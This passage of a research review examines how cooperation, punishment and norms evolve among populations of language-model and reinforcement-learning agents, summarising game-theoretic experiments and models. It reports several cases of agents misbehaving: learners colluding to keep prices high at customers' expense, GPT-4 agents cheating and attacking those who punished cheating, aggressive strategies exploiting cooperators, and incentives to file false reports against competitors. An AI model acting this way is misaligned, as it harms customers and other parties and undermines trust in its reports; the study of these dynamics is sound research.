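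It is also unclear how much of Claude's rise came from selection. Its best run had only six generations in which the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This looks like mutation bias, introduced when the model rewrites the advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they didn't rule this out, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral control to their experiment.

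In a second version, a donor could instead spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Claude's populations became richer, Gemini's became poorer and GPT-4o's changed little. But Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about 4 in 7,200, compared with 14.29% for Gemini and 1.65% for GPT-4o. Punishment this rare can't have removed many free riders. The threat of it may have helped, or Claude's gain may be due to chance, since its results varied greatly between runs.

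### A thousand rounds with the same partner

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, played for 1,000 rounds against the same partner. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each prompt style, and GPT-4o turned them all into code.

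Each agent in these populations has an attitude and, before each match, draws one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random, so selection acts only on attitudes. All twelve agents play each other, and a Moran process copies them in proportion to their total payoffs until only one attitude remains. The population starts with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two with each of the other attitudes.

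Selection favours an attitude only if it wins a larger share of runs than its share of the starting population. If payoffs had no effect, each of the twelve agents would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population, so aggression would win 33% of runs from the equal start and 67% from the aggressive majority.

GPT-4o's strategies from the basic prompt show how the starting mix matters. The table gives the average payoff per round of each attitude against the opponent on the left:

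| Opponent | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Neutral earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive strategy earns more than its opponent, but the opponent retaliates and both end up with much less than 3 a round. When the three attitudes start in equal numbers, a cooperative agent averages 2.47 a round and an aggressive one 2.08. Aggression won 14% of these runs. When eight of the twelve agents start out aggressive, all three attitudes average 1.94, so none has an advantage. Aggression won 66% of these runs, almost exactly its starting share. With nine aggressive agents, aggression would have earned the most on average.

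### The same test on newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. All three studies used three prompts. One describes the game directly, one disguises it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and one makes the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy. In the noisy versions, each move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The ranges below cover every combination of model and prompt:

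| Start of the run | Aggression's starting share | Aggressive wins, 2025 models | Aggressive wins, May 2026 models | Aggressive wins, Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares, no noise** | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| **Equal shares, noise** | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| **Aggressive majority, no noise** | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| **Aggressive majority, noise** | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

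When strategies started with equal shares and there was no noise, aggression won less often than its starting share in all 30 combinations. In the last row, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, but it started with 67% of the population. It won more often than that in three of the twelve combinations in May and in six of the twelve with Chinese models.

The disguised prompt produced the highest figure in each of the two 2026 studies, 77% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in May and 80% with GLM-5.1 among the Chinese models. Even without noise, these models' cooperative strategies earned only 0.99 and 1.17 against aggressive strategies, which earned 1.29 and 1.54 against each other, so cooperation could not spread again once aggression was common.

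The differences between companies are larger than the difference between countries. With the basic prompt, equal shares and no noise, aggression won 9% of runs for DeepSeek, 8% for GLM, 2% for Kimi and 1% for Qwen. These four Chinese models average 5%, the same as the four Western models. The Chinese results don't depend much on coding ability, because GPT-5.4 Mini translated all the strategies into code. When a second model retranslated a tenth of them, aggression's share of wins changed by at most 4 percentage points.

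Zúñiga Bolívar also counts the combinations in which cooperative agents win more runs than neutral ones. This count is less informative because the two kinds almost always cooperate with each other. For the Chinese models, the partial retranslation was enough to raise the count from six to nine of the twelve combinations.

Each of these results comes from a single set of 75 strategies per model and prompt. Running selection 500 times measures how consistently selection acts on those strategies, but another 75 from the same model might behave differently.

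### Self-critique

Models wrote more successful aggressive strategies when they criticised and rewrote their first attempt. Zúñiga Bolívar measures this by dividing the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, so that 1 means parity. The arrows run from the basic prompt to the one with self-critique:

| Model | Aggressive payoff ÷ cooperative payoff | Payoff when two aggressive strategies meet | Aggressive wins from equal shares, no noise |
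|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.61 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 2.43 | 2% → 23% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.51 → 0.82 | 1.23 → 1.49 | 2% → 21% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.81 → 0.93 | 1.99 → 2.16 | 14% → 27% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 0.45 → 0.58 | 1.02 → 1.07 | 2% → 4% |

The ratio also rose for all four Chinese models. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues warned that narrowing this gap could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. How dangerous it is depends on why the gap narrows.

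Claude's aggressive strategies did better after self-critique mainly because they became less aggressive. Its cooperative strategies had cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, and self-critique reduced the difference to 16 points. When populations started with an aggressive majority and there was no noise, aggressive strategies won 59% of the time, up from 12%. But a population they take over now earns 2.43 points a round instead of 1.00. If every other outcome is worth the full 3 points, the expected payoff of the final population fell only from 2.76 to 2.66.

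Gemini 2.5 Flash is a more worrying case because, after self-critique, its aggressive strategies exploited cooperative ones. Before self-critique, each side earned 1.24 when they met. Afterwards, the aggressive side earned 2.29 and the cooperative side 1.47. An all-aggressive population still earned only 1.49.

### Why noise helps aggression

Noise makes retaliation less reliable, since a partner's defection may be an accident. Tit-for-tat shows the effect in its simplest form. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. With the same payoffs and a 10% error rate, the long-run averages are:

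| | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat** | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| **Tit-for-tat against a constant defector** | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| **Constant defector against tit-for-tat** | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| **Constant defector against its own kind** | 1.00 | 1.29 |

Noise reduces what tit-for-tat players earn together by a quarter, while defectors gain from their partners' accidental cooperation. In matches of 1,000 rounds without noise, tit-for-tat can spread in a large population of defectors once it makes up about 0.05% of the population, but with 10% noise it needs to make up about 12%.

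More forgiving strategies lose less to noise. In the 2025 experiment, noise cut the payoff from 2.99 to 2.07 when two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played each other, but only from 3.00 to 2.62 for GPT-4o's. Qwen3-Max's results changed the most. With its basic prompt, aggressive strategies won 1% of runs from equal shares without noise and 44% with it. When they started in the majority, noise raised their wins from 19% to 77%. This may be because Qwen's cooperative strategies never forgave a defection. The first accidental defection would then end cooperation for the rest of the match and remove most of their advantage.

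### Users who copy better-paid peers

The later study by Willis and colleagues (2026) has 512 simulated users who each choose a language model and a Collective or Selfish attitude, and tend to copy peers with higher payoffs. The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The agents play in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds and see only how many of the others cooperated in the last round.

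One of the three games is the public goods game with a pot that doubles. The other two are:

- a collective-risk game, where contributing costs a player 1 and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes;
- a common-pool game, where players harvest a shared stock and can take either a modest amount or twice as much. The stock regrows if they are modest. If everyone takes double in the first round, nothing is left and it never recovers.

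After 2,000 generations, the users had settled into the following pattern. Welfare efficiency is 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% for the highest:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
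| **Common pool** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Without selection, chance and random switching would keep the Collective share at 50% on average. The share ended above that only in the common-pool game with small groups, and Selfish users dominated whenever groups had 64 members.

In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24%, so the figure of 23% does not show that large groups sometimes avoided disaster. Contributing nothing scores above zero because zero represents the worst possible outcome, in which contributors fall one short of the threshold and waste their contributions.

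Selfish instructions didn't always lead to poor results. When Willis and colleagues raised the intensity of selection β from 1 to 4, the Collective share in small common-pool groups fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. At β = 4, 87% of users had Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and Gemini's Selfish programs take little enough to preserve the stock in a group of four. Gemini does much worse in large groups. With 64 players, welfare reached only about 50% even when all the programs were Gemini's Collective ones.

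### Why large groups fail

Free riding in the public goods game is more tempting in a group of 64 because a contributor gets back very little of what it puts in. Players also see only a total, so they can't retaliate against a free rider without hurting everyone who contributed.

Such blunt retaliation can still work in a small group. Gemini's Collective strategies came closest to cooperating only if all three other players did so last time. When everyone in a group of four follows this rule, a player that defects once earns 2.5 instead of 2 in that round, but then the others stop contributing and each player earns 1 a round. In a group of 64, such a strict rule would fail as soon as any one player defected. A more tolerant rule would let several free riders go unpunished, and each would earn 1 more per round than a contributor.

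Reciprocity within the 20 rounds is probably a better explanation than group selection for why Collective users did better in small groups. Willis and colleagues suggest group selection because some small groups consist only of Collective users by luck and do very well. But in their own robustness check, each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out lucky groupings, and the results barely changed.

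The outcome in large groups isn't limited to one value of β either. At β = 0.25, between 23% and 36% of users in groups of 64 were Collective, but welfare was still only 19% to 26%. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports more generally that interaction between language models can amplify their individual biases or even reverse their preferences, and that these effects vary nonlinearly with group size.

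### Why the studies disagree

Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent tension between his finding that cooperation persists and the collapse that Willis and colleagues found in 2026. The choice of model can't be the main reason for the difference, because both experiments used GPT-5.4 Mini. In the repeated two-player game, its aggressive agents won only 2% to 12% of the runs that started from equal shares and had no noise. In public goods groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish instruction spread to 65% of all users.

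The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Who plays together | What an agent sees | What spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Two strangers, once | Up to three past gifts | Written advice | Cooperation rose with Claude and fell with GPT-4o |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar | Two agents, for 1,000 rounds | Every move its partner made | An attitude | Aggression usually lost ground, less so with noise |
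| Willis and colleagues (2026) | Groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds | How many others cooperated | A model and an attitude | Cooperation partly survived in small groups and collapsed in large ones |

Cooperation probably depends most on how long a relationship lasts and whether agents can identify their partners. An agent that exploits the same partner for 1,000 rounds faces almost 1,000 rounds of retaliation aimed at it alone. In a large anonymous group, the others can't single it out to retaliate. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since its generosity declined among strangers in the donor game and its aggressive strategies did poorly in long matches. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) had 50 GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks while their prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted throughout, though its stability depended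 heavily on the network.

What agents inherit also affects the results. When the two-player experiments start with equal numbers of each attitude, a third of the agents are neutral. Neutral strategies mostly cooperate, so aggressive agents start in a population where two thirds lean towards cooperation. Those runs also end once one attitude takes over, whereas the 512 users occasionally switch instructions at random, so Selfish instructions can always reappear and spread.

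"Aggressive" and "selfish" are different instructions. A selfish player who expects to keep playing for a long time has good reason to cooperate with a partner that retaliates, whereas an aggressive player has been told to attack. The aggressive agents may have done poorly partly because their instructions were bad, and a population of agents told to maximise their own payoffs might do better.

None of the 2026 experiments used the strongest models available at the end of that year. Willis and colleagues chose small models at low reasoning effort to keep costs down. Zúñiga Bolívar tested models ranging from GPT-5.4 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was Google's premium model at the time, but newer models have since overtaken it. Stronger models might write cooperative strategies that are harder to exploit, or aggressive strategies that are better at exploiting others. The self-critique experiments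 give some support to both possibilities.

### Large groups and large populations

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) changed only the size of the population in which agents compete, keeping the groups that play together at six players. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a pool in each of ten rounds. The group's target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the pool ends below the target, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with probability p.

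Players keep 20 units on average if the group reaches the target and an expected 40 × (1 − p) if they contribute nothing, so reaching the target is better only when the risk p is above one half. Four of the five models tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) nevertheless contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than necessary. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when p was zero, when there was no loss to prevent.

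These habits can be quite fragile, even though they may look like ethical constraints. With a neutrally worded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units at zero risk. When the prompt added that only the model's own final payoff mattered, the model contributed 0.3. At a risk of 10%, the same sentence lowered its contribution only from about 21 to about 20 units, even though contributing nothing would have given it a much higher payoff.

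Qwen usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last round. In a group with five Gemini agents that each pay exactly 20, this leaves the pool at 118, two short of the target. If the risk is 90%, the expected payoffs are:

| | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| **Six Gemini agents, target reached** | 20.0 | – |
| **Five Gemini agents and one Qwen, target missed** | 2.0 | 2.2 |

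A single Qwen agent often causes its group to miss the target, yet it still earns more than the other members. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents never missed it. All members share the same pool and face the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less always earns more within the group, unless the catastrophe is certain and leaves everyone with nothing.

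Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from 1,500 games between mixed groups, and from games between copies of each model, to calculate which model would spread by imitation. When the whole population is one group of six, agents compare themselves only with members of their own group, and Qwen does best. At 90% risk, the groups that this selection produces reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model is picked at random. In a population of 30, an agent's peers may have played in groups that succeeded, so causing a failure becomes a disadvantage. Gemini then does best at risks of 50% and 90%, though Qwen still does best at 10%. Gemini's advantage at the two higher risks appears with only seven or eight agents.

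This result is consistent with the collapse in groups of 64, because the groups here stay small and every member's contributions are visible. It also means that a test on a single group can favour the wrong model. The calculation assumes that new models enter rarely, and the winner can change if selection is weak or if one of the five models is removed. The calculation also uses payoffs from the original prompt, which called the pool a "climate account" and did not state the agents' goal.

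## Can punishment keep a norm in place?

Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma raises an agent's payoff by 1, so a penalty larger than 1 removes the incentive to defect. But somebody has to impose the penalty, which takes effort or money, and the better behaviour that results also benefits agents who never punish anyone. Robert Axelrod, who ran the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, built an influential model of this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

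### Axelrod's norms game

The model has 20 agents, and each inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with one of eight values from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent gets one chance to defect. The probability that any particular other agent would see the defection is S, a random number between 0 and 1 that is drawn anew for each chance. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than S. Any agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

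| Event | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|
| **An agent defects** | The defector gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1 |
| **An agent punishes a defector** | The punisher loses 2, and the defector loses 9 |

If nobody defects, everybody earns 0. If all 20 agents defect at every chance and nobody punishes, each gains 3 and loses 19, for a net −16 a round. After four rounds, agents at least one standard deviation above the average payoff leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Mutations occasionally change a trait.

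Selection depends on how an agent does compared with the others. A defector gains 3 while everyone else loses 1, so it moves ahead by 4. If the others have vengefulness V, their punishments take 19 × 9 × S × V from the defector on average and cost each of them 2 × S × V. The defector's lead is therefore

4 − 169 × S × V.

When S is one half, the lead disappears once V is above about 5%, so a little vengefulness is enough to make most defections unprofitable, and boldness falls.

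But an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes another. The target loses 9, which lowers the average score of the 19 agents other than the punisher by only 0.47, so the punisher falls behind them by about 1.5 points. Selection therefore tends to reduce vengefulness, and once vengefulness is low enough, boldness rises again and the norm collapses.

Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm should usually collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had predicted.

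### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm about how to treat people who fail to enforce another norm. In the metanorms game, if an agent sees a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same probability S of noticing. An agent that notices punishes the non-punisher with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, the punisher loses 2 and the target loses 9.

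Letting a defection pass still spares an agent a loss of 2, but it now brings an expected loss of 18 × 9 × S × V, about 40 if S and V are both one half. An agent therefore does better by being vengeful when defections are reasonably visible and others are vengeful too. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

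Galan and Izquierdo found the same after 100 generations, when nearly all of their 1,000 runs had an established norm. As the runs continued, however, the norm usually collapsed. Starting conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually take the population from any state to any other. Other changes to the model also affected the result:

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened |
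|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapsed much sooner and rarely recovered |
| Punishing a non-punisher costs 0.2 and inflicts 0.9 | The norm collapsed quickly |
| Agents compete in random pairs, and the higher earner leaves a copy | The norm collapsed quickly, almost for good |
| Defecting gains 10 instead of 3 | The norm held in almost all runs |

The milder penalty for non-punishers is arguably more realistic. People may complain about a colleague who arrives late for a meeting, but they seldom complain as much about those who said nothing. In Axelrod's version, an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but it can lose up to 171 in punishments for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

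A greater temptation to defect protects the norm because agents can enforce a norm only when someone breaks it. When boldness is close to zero, there are hardly any defections, so vengeful and forgiving agents earn the same and vengefulness can drift up or down by chance. If vengefulness is low when a bold mutant appears, the mutant does well and the norm breaks down. A lower mutation rate gives vengefulness more time to drift between defections.

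In a fully vengeful population, an agent with boldness of 1/7, the lowest value above zero, falls behind by about 1.15 a round when defecting gains 3, so selection removes it quickly. When defecting gains 10, it falls behind by only about 0.15, so such agents last longer and their defections keep exposing anyone who has stopped punishing. Galan and Izquierdo found that a milder punishment for defectors had much the same effect as a larger gain from defecting.

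Axelrod also assumed that a single trait controls both kinds of punishment, so an agent can't punish defectors without also punishing those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without this link, because agents could then follow the norm without giving up any of their payoff to enforce it. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supports Axelrod's result and does not find the link necessary. Even so, the model is better evidence that metanorms can delay a norm's collapse than that they can prevent it.

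### The second-order free rider

Agents that keep a norm but leave others to pay for enforcing it are second-order free riders. They can undermine the norm without ever breaking it. To see how, take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and add punishers, which always cooperate and pay 0.5 to take 2 away from any partner that defects. Plain cooperators also always cooperate but never punish. In the rows without defectors, the last column gives what a single newcomer that defects would earn:

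| Punishers | Plain cooperators | Defectors | Punisher earns | Plain cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.75 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.75 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

Defectors earn less than plain cooperators, who cooperate but don't punish, as long as punishers make up more than half of the population. But punishers never earn more than plain cooperators. When everyone cooperates, the two earn the same, so only chance determines which becomes more common. In a population of 100 that starts with 80 punishers and no defectors, the number of punishers has a 40% chance of falling to 50 before it reaches 100. If it falls any further, defectors can spread again.

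Having a few defectors, or agents that defect by mistake, doesn't solve the problem that each agent has reason to leave punishment to others. Their defections don't prompt agents to keep punishing, and they give cooperators who don't punish a small advantage over those who do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the same dilemma arose among members of the sanctioning institution that reasoning models could join in the public goods game.

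Penalising plain cooperators, as Axelrod did, recreates the problem, because agents who punish defectors but not plain cooperators also gain a small advantage by punishing less. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubt that real people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on indefinitely. They also criticise two simpler solutions. Assuming that a state does the punishing doesn't explain how people enforced norms before there were states. Assuming that punishing puts the punisher at no disadvantage doesn't work either, because even a tiny disadvantage brings the problem back.

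The objection about states matters less for artificial agents, because a company can build an enforcer before any agents arrive, but it still applies to agents that have to police one another.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd's own answer relies on the fact that people copy what is common as well as what is successful. In their model, the share p of agents that punish changes by

p(1 − p) × [(1 − α) × payoff advantage + α × (2p − 1)],

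where the payoff advantage runs from −1 to 1, and α is the strength of conformity. At α = 0, agents only copy success. The last term is positive when more than half the population punishes, so conformity then makes punishment more common still.

Conformity can't easily sustain cooperation by itself. Without punishment, α would have to be above one half, and at that level no new behaviour could ever spread, however good it was. But punishers have a much smaller disadvantage to overcome. If nearly everyone cooperates, they pay only when someone defects by mistake. The conformity needed to keep them is then roughly

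error rate × cost of punishing ÷ loss to the punished agent.

If agents make mistakes 5% of the time and a punisher loses a quarter as much payoff as the agent it punishes, the threshold for the strength of conformity is about 1.3%. The threshold is lower at higher levels, where agents punish those who failed to punish, because punishment is needed there only when several mistakes coincide. Even very weak conformity is therefore enough to keep punishment stable at some level. Agents then get a higher payoff by punishing at the level below, which makes punishment stable there too, and this continues down the levels until agents do better by cooperating.

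The calculation is convincing for a norm that most agents already enforce. But when fewer than half do, the same term makes punishment rarer, so conformity protects a population of defectors just as well. Users who choose an AI model partly because it is popular would be copying the majority in this sense, and their choices would sustain whatever the popular model does.

### Paying in advance, and being known to punish

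Agents could also fund enforcement before anyone has defected. Suppose that each agent in the example above contributes 0.1 a round to a fund that fines defectors. When everyone complies, contributors earn 1.9 and a cooperator that doesn't contribute earns 2, so contributors are at a disadvantage unless the fund fines non-contributors too. It can do so because failure to contribute is visible even when nobody defects. A fine above 0.1 makes contributing the better choice, so enforcers no longer drift away unnoticed.

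Every agent pays 0.1 a round for this security for as long as the norm lasts. The fund also needs enough contributors at the start to pay for its fines. Sharing the work can lower the cost for each punisher. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which groups punish cheaters collectively. If five agents split the cost of 0.5, each pays 0.1, but an agent that doesn't take part still saves that 0.1.

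A reputation for punishing can benefit the punisher directly. Suppose that would-be defectors recognise a punisher with probability q. Those that recognise it do better to cooperate, which gets them 2, than to cheat, which gets them 3 − 2 = 1. A punisher therefore earns 2q − 0.5(1 − q) on average when it meets a would-be defector, while a plain cooperator earns nothing. Punishing earns more than plain cooperation in these encounters once q is above 20%.

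Of these answers, reputation depends least on other agents' willingness to make sacrifices, since each punisher gets the benefit itself. However, an agent can look vengeful without being so. Nobody can test whether it would punish while everyone complies, and old records of who punished whom become less informative as agents change.

Some societies have made punishment profitable. In medieval Iceland, an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful, and citizens could then take an outlaw's property without consequences. This gives people a motive to enforce the law, but also to have innocent people declared outlaws.

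### "Or anything else"

In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences. This works if punishment leaves agents worse off for breaking the rule than for keeping it, and if agents also punish those who don't enforce it.

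The example above shows why. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, but the partner's gain doesn't affect whether the agent should comply. The agent compares its cost of 1 with the expected punishment, which is 2 times the share of punishers. If a rule instead required every agent to destroy 1 unit in each round, obeying would still cost 1 and disobeying would bring the same expected punishment. This pointless rule would therefore also be worth obeying once punishers made up half the population, although it would leave everybody poorer.

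Enforcement can therefore explain why a norm lasts, but it is no evidence that the norm is good. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, add that the behaviour a group begins to enforce depends on accidents of history, so similar groups can end up with different customs. They cite a 2020 experiment in which reinforcement learners acted as sellers and set prices in a simulated market. The learners kept prices above the competitive level, which benefited them at their customers' expense, and punished undercutting with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices.

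Competition between groups could favour the better norms. Group selection usually fails because groups soon become similar, but punishing newcomers who break the local rule helps to keep groups different. Henrich and Boyd propose that cooperation, once stable in one group, can spread to others through such competition. This requires groups that compete, and it favours whatever helps a group win, which may include harming outsiders.

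### Learning to enforce

In all these models, agents know how to punish from the start. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that had to learn how. Their reinforcement learners saw a small two-dimensional world as raw pixels and began by moving at random. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time.

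Eating a berry earned 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for an agent to learn which berry had harmed it. Agents could also fire a beam at one another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. The second had a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. Breaking it marked an agent by changing the colour other agents saw, and anyone who hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third set kept this taboo and added a second one, which the researchers call a silly rule, on eating a harmless berry.

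Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of taboos, but never without taboos. With taboos, the group also eventually earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Agents first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Compliance came last because agents can't learn from a taboo until others enforce it reliably.

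The silly rule made learning faster. With two forbidden berries, agents had more offenders to practise on, and finding and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the rule. For a while in the middle of training, groups with the silly rule earned more than those with only the useful one. The difference was significant in three of ten periods, and in two after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also put trained agents alone in a room with a single object. Agents from the silly-rule groups avoided the poisonous berry more and were quicker to shoot a marked agent.

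This gives an arbitrary norm a possible benefit, though Boyd and Richerson's argument doesn't depend on one. But the 15-point reward removes the second-order problem, since every agent gains from enforcing. The experiment therefore shows how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not whether they would keep enforcing it if doing so left them worse off. The researchers also chose the taboos, rather than letting populations select them, so useless rules had no opportunity to displace useful ones.

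### Metanorms among language models

Language models don't need this training because they start with a concept of punishment. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's game with discussion. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. The game then revealed the scores and who had cheated. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Each agent's prompt set its boldness and vengefulness on a scale from 1 to 7.

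Punishment was most common when both traits were high, but even then it varied greatly. In two of ten trials, agents kept each other in check and nobody punished anyone. In two others, almost everyone cheated and punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disrupting order. In two more, cheaters retaliated on behalf of other cheaters.

Horiguchi and colleagues regard the attacks on punishers as a kind of metanorm that emerged through conversation. The attacks are a norm about enforcement, but the opposite of Axelrod's, which protects a rule by punishing those who fail to enforce it. These agents protected cheating by attacking those who punished it. This is a small example of punishment supporting "anything else" besides cooperation, although the prompts had made the agents bold and vengeful.

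The payoffs also differ from Axelrod's. Cheating gains the cheater 30 points and takes nothing from the others, so if everyone cheats and nobody punishes, everyone is better off. A rule against cheating therefore protects no one's score, and it resembles Köster and colleagues' silly rule more than a solution to a social dilemma.

Horiguchi and colleagues then added selection. In each of 40 generations, the two highest scorers left two copies each, the next three left one each, and the bottom two left none. One agent also had a trait reset at random. Average boldness and vengefulness came to fluctuate around the middle of the scale, while punishment rose at first and then settled. Moderate traits may have been the most successful, but random resets also pull averages towards the middle, and there was no control run without selection.

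When agents inherited short written personalities instead of numbers, the results of five trials diverged. One population had many cheaters, while two others eliminated them quickly. This would be expected if punishment can support different norms, but the trials also began with different personalities, which may also explain the divergence. The trials lasted only 40 generations, and even Axelrod's 100 generations were too few to reveal the later collapse.

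Group size also affects whether punishing puts an agent ahead of the others. In a group of seven, a punishment takes 20 from the punisher and lowers the average of the other six by 15, so the punisher loses only 5 relative to them. In a group of five, the same punishment would lower the average of the other four by 22.5, so the punisher would gain 2.5 relative to them, whether or not its target had cheated. Experiments with few agents can therefore favour punishment for reasons unrelated to any norm.

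### What does a penalty do to a language model?

Punishment can change how an agent behaves, or it can lower the agent's score so that selection leaves fewer copies of it. Changing behaviour requires what Anagnou and Salge call a stake, something the agent acts as if it cares about. In most experiments, the prompt supplies one by describing points or telling the agent to maximise them. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" may have no score, and it is hard to predict which penalties would affect it.

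Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may apologise for breaking a rule and promise to change, then carry on as before, so they propose judging norms by actions alone. A behaviour maintained by punishment should usually disappear when agents can no longer punish, unless they have internalised it. If the behaviour is a norm rather than the only possible outcome, repeated runs under similar conditions should sometimes settle on a different behaviour. In the donor game, populations of Claude agents became more generous even without punishment, so punishment can't have been essential there.

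Models may also punish too readily. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) used 450 scenarios to test how well models predict people's reactions to broken norms. It warns that models can give too much weight to punishment and too little to the tolerance and restraint people often show. The study tested predictions rather than behaviour, but Gemini's agents in the donor game did punish often and became poorer. An agent that punishes every small lapse could harm its group more than the lapses do.

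*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies enforcement in settings where one agent's gain is another's loss, such as a contest for users' attention. The agents' prompts state the norms, for example a ban on toxic posts, and agents can report one another. In the simplest version, every report gets the accused agent removed, and it earns nothing from then on.

This largely solves the second-order problem, because a report removes a competitor. If three sellers share a market worth 90 equally, each earns 30, and removing one raises the others to 45. But the reporter gains the same 15 whether or not the accused broke a rule, so selection would favour agents that make false reports. The paper goes on to explore more robust mechanisms. Checking reports takes resources, though, and competing agents have little reason to volunteer them.

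## How does one convention displace another, and can a designer choose which?

Some norms hardly need enforcement. In a country where everyone drives on the left, the police rarely have to intervene because a driver who keeps right puts themselves in danger. This kind of norm is called a convention. Once nearly everyone follows a convention, nobody gains by breaking it alone, so even a bad one can last.

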